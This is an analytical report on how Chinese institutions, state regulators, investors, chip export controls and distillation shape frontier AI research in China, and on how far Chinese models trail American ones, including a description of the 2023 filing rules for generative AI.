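# How institutions, state oversight and investors shape frontier AI research in China

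## Who does frontier AI research in China and who oversees it

Frontier AI research means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most of it takes place in the United States and China. In China, private companies do most of it. The government registers their products before launch, invests in some of the companies and in certain cases decides who may own them. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judges that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulation for about four years. Over the same period, Chinese models closed much of the gap with the best American ones. It is an open question how much the state and the companies' investors sped up or slowed this research.

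Building such models takes compute, the processing power of large numbers of advanced chips. Engineers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training produces the model's weights, which are its numerical settings. Chinese developers often release theirs as open weights, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. The capability gap between the two countries is the number of months Chinese models take to match the scores of the best American models. Some developers pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though Chinese documents also use the term more loosely for general-purpose AI.

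### The organisations

Dozens of companies in China produce competitive AI models, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. In the United States, three companies compete at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Technology companies and start-ups build most of the Chinese models, and state-backed laboratories and universities also do research.

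The large technology companies can fund their models from their other businesses. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a research division called Seed. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes Hunyuan, and the search company Baidu makes ERNIE. Alibaba and Tencent's combined capital spending on AI was about 120 billion yuan (some $18 billion) in one quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Alibaba also designs chips, and its chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was already training its next Qwen model on them, though OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* notes that it has not disclosed the scale.

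The start-ups have little besides their models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax and StepFun have their own model families. These firms are small by American standards. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. They also earn little, and Huxiu puts the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at roughly $2 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates that those three plus Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax have AI revenue of about $11 billion, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*. The start-ups therefore have to keep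 raising money, which gives their investors influence over them that no investor has over Alibaba's models.

The state-backed laboratories include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which built WuDao, an early family of large models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, which do broader research. Tsinghua and Zhejiang University are prominent among the universities. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, credits private technology firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI and treats state support as a supplement. These groups sometimes overlap. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trains large models on Huawei chips, according to *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* in the state newspaper Global Times. Meituan, a food-delivery company, also trains its own model on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 that model ranked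 among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

### The agencies

No single ministry governs AI in China. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describe much the same division of responsibility.

| Body | Main task in AI | Hold over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Registration and testing before public launch |
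| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy | Computing infrastructure, funding, a say when AI firms restructure overseas |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses of AI | Technical standards, certification, ethics review |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on scientific strategy | Money for major national projects |
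| Ministry of Commerce | Manages foreign trade | Export controls on technology |

The cyberspace regulator oversees AI most directly. It regulates online content, and it wrote its early AI rules to keep recommendation feeds and chatbots from undermining censorship. In roughly the past two years, it has also begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so Asia Society expects its warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly.

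The NDRC is mainly responsible for economic growth. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and exposed how far Chinese models lagged, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well. One visible sign of the NDRC's role is that it signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, directly after the cyberspace regulator. The order of signatures on Chinese regulations partly reflects rank, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*.

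The science ministry has moved away from rule-making and now concentrates on strategy and research funding. Since 2023 it has served as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. In October 2026 it joined the commerce ministry in proposing export controls on AI models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines the draft in detail. The commerce ministry runs such controls, but Asia Society observes that the NDRC and other higher-ranking bodies can intervene in sensitive cases.

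Most of these powers apply to products, deals or exports, but ethics review applies to research itself. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics review (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that companies, universities and institutes that do AI research must set up ethics committees, and that the procedure varies with the project's risk. Each committee is part of the institution whose work it reviews, so this is probably a lighter check than approval by an outside regulator.

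Asia Society finds that no body in Beijing has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and broad authority over them. Developers therefore deal with several offices that have different aims, none of which is responsible for deciding how fast frontier research should go.

### From Beijing to the provinces

The central government's technology plans seldom specify who must do what. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, calls this approach "call-and-response". The leadership announces a broad priority, and local officials, companies and universities respond with their own projects. Officials who act on the priority can expect better appraisals and faster promotion. After the national AI plan of 2017, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in, and a district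 police bureau in Beijing bought person-tracking software. More recently, the north-eastern province of Liaoning set a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027.

Officials compete for promotion because it is scarce. Each province has a Party secretary and a governor, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, decides which of them to promote. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) found that 187 provincial leaders between 1993 and 2009 had a 7% chance of promotion in any given year and a 26% chance over a whole term. The leadership judges them on economic growth, and ties to Politburo members may also help. Economists since Zhou Li'an (2007) have modelled the system as a contest among officials. *Contest in Multitasking* (2023), which reviews this literature, cites work on 249 cities by Zhao Jialing and a co-author, which found that officials imitate one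 another's decisions when superiors grade them relative to one another.

None of that research is about AI, and the data on provincial leaders end in 2009, but imitation would help explain why so many places chose AI at once. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) counted 1,343 policies with AI-related keywords between 2016 and 2022. Many local governments offered businesses cash subsidies and tax reductions to adopt AI, which is different from paying a laboratory to train a frontier model. Singer and Sheehan doubt that it would make economic sense for every province to train one. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's let a province build its own applications at a fraction of the cost.

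Local governments also have less to spend than they did in 2017. Sheehan cites figures from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that show their fiscal revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because land sales have fallen sharply. Beijing has also begun to warn against the rush to invest that its own signals set off. In guidelines of October 2026, the Party and cabinet told officials to avoid "swarm-like" investment in high technology and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses, as The Standard reported in *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. Officials who want promotion still have a reason to announce AI projects, but they now have a reason to keep them small.

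### Tightening and loosening since 2017

China's central government has both tightened and loosened its control over AI since 2017. Singer and Sheehan divide these years into four periods and argue that the state of the economy and the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology drive the changes. In their account, Beijing tightens control when both are strong and loosens it when both are weak.

In the first period, from 2017 to early 2020, the economy grew by about 6.5% a year, but leaders saw China as catching up in AI. They set ambitious goals and few rules, with the science ministry in the lead. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

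By 2020 Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and in 2021 economic growth rebounded to 8.4%. The leadership concluded that it could now tighten control, and it cracked down on the largest technology companies. The cyberspace regulator issued new rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and replaced the science ministry as the leading agency.

ChatGPT ended that confidence in late 2022, at a bad time for China. Economic growth for the year fell to 3.1%, crowds protested against pandemic lockdowns, and the United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips. In April 2023 the cyberspace regulator published draft rules for generative AI that developers could not realistically have met. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was considerably milder. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law.

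The fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leaders' confidence while the economy stayed weak. For the first time the two conditions favoured opposite policies, and Singer and Sheehan, writing in July 2025, would not predict which would prevail. Beijing has since pursued both development and control. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy. In May 2026 three agencies issued joint opinions on AI agents that covered both development and security, which Trivium China summarised in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). By September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was calling for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The draft export controls followed a month later.

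The scheme fits these events fairly well, but it rests on only three completed periods, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries in hindsight. The first period fits less well, because growth was healthy but control stayed light. Confidence in the technology seems to have mattered more then. Singer and Sheehan also offer a second explanation for the easing after 2023. Regulators may have relaxed partly because they had come to understand the product. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan threatens the Party less than a post that spreads to millions.

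### Channels of influence and the three meanings of pace

Sheehan argues that regulation matters far less to AI progress than access to capital, researchers and computing power. That may well be right, but governments and investors also affect access to all three. They influence Chinese laboratories in four ways.

Permission to launch is the most visible form of state oversight. Under the filing system, a generative AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and register before it launches.

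Money comes from private and state sources. Venture funds invest on behalf of limited partners, who supply the capital but do not choose the companies. The funds' contracts with companies may include a redemption clause, which lets an investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a target such as a stock market listing. The state invests through government guidance funds, which officials sponsor to draw other capital into industries they favour, and through the national AI fund, which the government set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan.

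The state can also restrict companies' ownership and their employees' travel. Many Chinese start-ups have taken foreign investment through an offshore holding company that owns the business in China, and officials can object to this structure or to a sale. At DeepSeek, provincial authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet management, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports.

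Of the channels that shape AI research, Beijing has the least control over chips, because American export rules limit which ones Chinese companies can buy. The Chinese government responds by subsidising computing. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) describes how it also uses procurement mandates and informal guidance to steer state-linked data centres away from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Companies are still short of computing power. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said when he presented the company's M4 model that this had been the biggest constraint in building it. An assessment of China's own institutions has to separate their effects from any delay the chip shortage causes.

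These channels also differ in whether they affect the pace of research, release or adoption. The pace of research is how quickly laboratories make their best models more capable. The pace of release is how soon the public can use a model once it exists. The pace of adoption is how quickly companies, public offices and households start using AI.

The 2023 rules slowed the release of models, since some companies waited several months for approval, according to Sheehan. The wait did not stop research at the leading developers, which within two years had models that could compete with American ones. But the rules may have reduced the number of companies in the field, because others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications.

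The AI+ plan, by contrast, is mainly about adoption. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but these targets are too vague to measure precisely. The plan does not attribute these changes to AGI and contains little about frontier models. Qian warns that American observers often mistake Chinese policy documents like this one for achievements, and then mistake wide use of AI for progress at the frontier.

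The three kinds of pace affect one another. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have no mature business to fund them, so sales of current models must eventually pay for future training runs, and a start-up that cannot release or sell its models will struggle to keep up its research. Constraints on research can also delay releases. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Outsiders usually see only the date a model is released, and they cannot tell from that date whether the company was waiting for chips or for the regulator.

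## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much of the gap chips explain

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. The range is wide because evaluators choose different tests and some Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than others. Chinese developers use far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, but how much of the gap this explains is disputed.

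### How evaluators turn scores into months

Epoch AI combines scores on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Evaluators rarely run every model on every benchmark, so Epoch uses a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, linking the benchmarks through models that were run on several of them. A model gets a higher score if it does well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

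Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, scored 157.3 in the data that Epoch AI used on September 1. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so K3 was a little over four months behind. But K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that interval, K3 would be seven months behind, and at the top, less than three.

The gap was larger over a longer period. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI calculated from data through the end of 2025 that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

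A newer calculation by Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Epoch also finds an average gap of 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress because the index has lately risen by about 14 points a year. The two estimates use the same dataset, but the first counts back to an earlier release and the second converts points into time.

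The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks before seeing the results. It also downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it rented.

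CAISI's statistical method is similar to Epoch's but simpler. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times higher.

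DeepSeek's own results were far more favourable, showing V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The two sets of results differ mainly in the choice of tests. On public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On an abstract reasoning test with unpublished questions, the scores were 46% and 79%.

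CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so it might have an interest in showing that China is behind. Epoch has no role in the controls, and its index shows nearly the same gap. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was also the first American model to reach V4 Pro's level on Epoch's index, eight and a half months earlier. The two roughly agree on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as well, which was released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months, compared with seven on Epoch's scores.

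### Public tests, private tests and uneven skills

Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, because its questions circulate on the internet. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared models' results on public and private tests. Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be teaching to the test without meaning to, which would explain much of the difference between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's. This possibility also casts doubt on claims that rest mostly on public scores, such as the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* that the gap has "closed almost completely".

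An overall score also averages very different skills. On its release, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, which prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI reported much weaker results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 had to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

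Even so, the lag in cybersecurity has shrunk. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported the British institute's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where the institute had fewer scenarios and less confidence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found a lag near the top of that range for Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

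### Why Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth

The firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by a composite of many benchmarks. K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026. By September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. K3 fell in rank without getting worse, because rank depends on how many competitors release models that month. Small differences in score can also separate many places. On September 1 the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

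Artificial Analysis then changed its tests. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the change in the gap to the new tests, including one that measures how often a model invents answers, on which Chinese models did worse. American models had also improved sharply. Working out how much each contributed would require scoring the same models on both versions of the tests.

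A Chinese model can be many points behind American models but only three months late, if American scores jumped during those months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

Other measures can make the gap look too small. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, within 3% of the leading American model's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Scores bunch together as they approach a test's maximum, so a 3% gap there may correspond to several months of research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing old and new models on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its time.

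| Evaluator | Chinese model and release | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall capability, some private tests | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Composite of many benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
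| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as of December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

The figures for Epoch's overall index and for GLM-5.2 are measured from the release dates of the models that each evaluator matched. Six months is a reasonable middle value for 2026, but it measures the gap between public releases. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap in research is larger.

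### What the American chip controls restrict

The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls also cover the machines used to make such chips, which limits what Chinese manufacturers can produce. The rules have changed several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese customers, but its newest chips remained banned.

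Chinese developers partly got around the rules by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare computing capacity. Together with Zhipu's reported delays, this is fairly direct evidence that the tighter rules have an effect.

The chip shortage limits experiments as well as model size. Researchers need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and Qian argues that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit from the United States partly because their staff have less freedom to experiment. Chinese salaries are also about an eighth of American ones. China's abundant, cheap electricity helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian sees the supply of advanced chips and memory as the limit on computing power.

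### The size of training runs

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate of 3.4×10^24.

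The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside the models' scores on Epoch's index. Epoch calls the compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 140 |
| Grok 3 | US | April 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 139 |
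| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8×10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 | 144 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |

The largest Chinese training run here, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used less than a quarter of GPT-5's compute and about a thirtieth of that used for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It also used less than GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier, yet Qwen3-Max scored 18 points higher than GPT-4. If capability depended only on the size of the training run, Chinese models would have been at least 30 months behind in September 2025.

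In more extreme comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute, and Qwen3-235B Thinking came within about two points of Grok 4 with a hundredth. This is partly because xAI used its compute less effectively than OpenAI did. R1 also used a newer method, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Still, the figures show that results are not simply proportional to chips.

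The totals also leave out failed experiments, and training has changed since early 2024. At that time, laboratories used most of their compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now use much more of it for post-training, which teaches the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. A laboratory short of chips may have enough compute for one respectable pre-training run but then fall behind in the experiments that follow.

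The table also ends in 2025. The largest Chinese training runs have probably grown since Qwen3-Max, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

### The figures attributed to Liang Wenfeng

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently attributes nearly the whole gap to compute. Zhang reported this in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, citing minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are authentic.

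The minutes quote Liang attributing "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and gets comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. It hopes to cut the gap to three to six months. It has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which arrived in the two months before the report.

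The estimate of 12 to 18 months is well above CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. Liang may have been comparing his models with ones that American companies had not released. He was also speaking to investors during a funding round, where stressing a shortage of chips could help him raise money to buy more.

In the minutes, Liang reportedly said that the largest current models have about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced Chinese ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), on compute. The claim about affordability can be partly checked. By the rule of thumb, training a model of this size on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 7×10^25 FLOP. The 20,000 chips could do that in about 100 days if they match Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their top speed. The claim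 makes sense only if such a model also needs far more data, a great deal of post-training and many trial runs, or if DeepSeek needs most of its chips to serve users.

The claim is as much about money as about export rules, since the minutes mention lower Chinese investment in AI alongside the limits on buying chips. China's investors and state funds can help a company that cannot raise enough money to buy more of the chips on sale, but they can do very little for one that cannot buy the best chips at any price.

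### Beijing's own chip policy

Beijing also influences the supply of chips by steering state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and towards domestic suppliers, above all Huawei. It aims to build a chip industry that American rules cannot cut off. In the meantime, the policy can leave Chinese developers with fewer or worse chips than American law would allow.

Official pressure to use Chinese chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model in 2025. In August, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but ran into persistent technical faults, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept the Ascend chips for running the finished model, and released the model later than planned.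 If the account is right, this is one of the clearest cases of official pressure slowing frontier research in China. Someone who knew only that the model was late and Nvidia chips were scarce would have attributed the delay to US export controls.

Local governments added to the waste. Officials and companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the new computing capacity stood idle. A frontier training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, so chips scattered across provincial sites add to the national total without helping a laboratory such as DeepSeek.

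Huawei's chips have since become more useful. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, its 950 SuperPod, which links many chips together, is comparable in performance and price to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. The minutes give the performance loss as 1% to 2% when DeepSeek runs its models through its own programming language, and Huawei's production capacity as the main constraint. Meituan and China Telecom have trained large models on Chinese chips, though this may be slower.

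Individually, Huawei's chips compare much less well with Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do one quadrillion operations a second at 8 bits per number, a precision common in training, and two quadrillion at a lower precision. Tom's Hardware gives 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the kind of work. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei can compensate by linking more chips, but it then has to make more of them, and production is its greatest weakness.

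DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster of 160,000 Huawei AI chips. If they were all 950DTs running at 40% of their top speed, they could do about 5.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. DeepSeek could then train at a scale that no Chinese laboratory is known to have reached, but only if Huawei can deliver the chips and DeepSeek can keep so many of them working together.

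### Distillation

Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce compute by distilling American models, which means sending a strong model many questions and training their own model on its answers. This takes far less compute than finding the same abilities through trial and error. Companies throughout the industry also distill their own models, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The dispute is over whether Chinese companies distilled their rivals' models without permission. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models in "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Anthropic had separately accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. Beijing rejected the accusations as unfounded and pointed out that many companies use distillation.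 Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the allegations remained contested.

If the claims of distillation are even partly true, the measured gap understates the difference in research ability. A model that learned from Claude's answers may score within a few months of Claude, although its makers could not have reached that level so soon on their own. Distillation would also help to explain how Chinese models came so close with so little compute. But it cannot easily put them ahead, because they would run out of better models to copy.

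The Decoder raised the possibility that K3's uneven results may be a trace of this. The public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous requests, so a developer who copied their answers would collect plenty of good web pages and few working cyberattacks. K3 was strong at web design and weak at hacking. But it would show the same pattern if its developer had simply cared more about web design.

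American companies are making their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. These measures are reportedly already affecting DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to as much as nine months if the defences hold.

### Telling a chip gap from an institutional gap

A developer may be late because it is waiting for chips or for the regulator, or because its investors refused to pay for a larger training run. Outsiders can easily mistake a lack of funding for a chip shortage, because a company without money also ends up without chips. They can make the same mistake about the effects of official pressure to buy from Huawei. A finding that compute explains most of the gap would therefore not show who caused the shortage of compute.

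The history of the gap suggests that chips don't fully explain it. American chip export controls have been in force since 2022, and Chinese models drew closer for much of that time. Better methods must have offset some of the chip shortage, and distillation may have offset more of it. The gap might have closed completely without the controls, but no evidence can directly show whether it would have.

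Comparisons between Chinese companies are more useful, since they all face the same regulator and the same American rules. The richest company does not always have the best model. Alibaba can spend far more than Moonshot, but its Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 on Epoch's index in August 2026, just below the 157.3 of Moonshot's K3. The comparison would be stronger if the companies disclosed how much compute they used for each model.

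The tighter rental rules can also help isolate the effect of chips, because Chinese regulation and investors stayed much the same when the rules suddenly took effect. If companies that rented chips abroad now fall behind while those with chips at home do not, access to chips is the likely cause. A wider gap for Chinese companies in general would be weaker evidence, because defences against distillation and a group of much stronger American models arrived in the same few months.

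Isolating a delay caused by the regulator would require knowing when a company finished training a model and when the regulator approved it, but companies seldom publish these dates.

DeepSeek's summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of chips from those of money. If the minutes are right, most of its chips arrived between roughly May and July. It also closed its first outside funding round in late May, so the chips and the money came at almost the same time. Its April model was eight and a half months behind on Epoch's index, and the version of V4 Pro that it released on August 13 was about six months behind. That improvement is fragile, because the lag would have been eight months if the August model had scored just over a tenth of a point lower.

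## Filing before launch: the registration of generative AI services

A Chinese company needs the cyberspace regulator's approval to offer a model to the public in mainland China, but not to train one. Seven agencies set this requirement in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which they issued on July 10, 2023, and which took effect on August 15. If reviews delayed every new model for months, the filing system could explain much of the gap between Chinese and American models.

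### What the Interim Measures require

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English translation, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They also cover companies that offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

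Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The exemption has no limit on compute or capability, so a laboratory could train a frontier model and use it internally without filing.

The exemption gives less freedom to a company that intends to launch its model, because Article 7 regulates training itself. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. A developer cannot easily remove a document from a model after training, so it has to follow these rules while the project is still research.

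The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have made compliance much harder. Singer and Sheehan report that it required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve the same four qualities in training data.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as calls to overturn the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithms. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules, which protects Chinese developers from some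 competition at home.

### The steps of a filing

Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructs the procedure from official documents and from April to June 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and described a process that changed every few months.

The regulator opened its algorithm registry in March 2022 for recommendation feeds. Companies could launch a feed and register it within the next ten working days. Generative AI companies still go through this registration, which is largely a formality. If a product is open to the public, the authorities then ask for a second, much harder filing. Officials seem to interpret "public" broadly and may include some products meant only for businesses.

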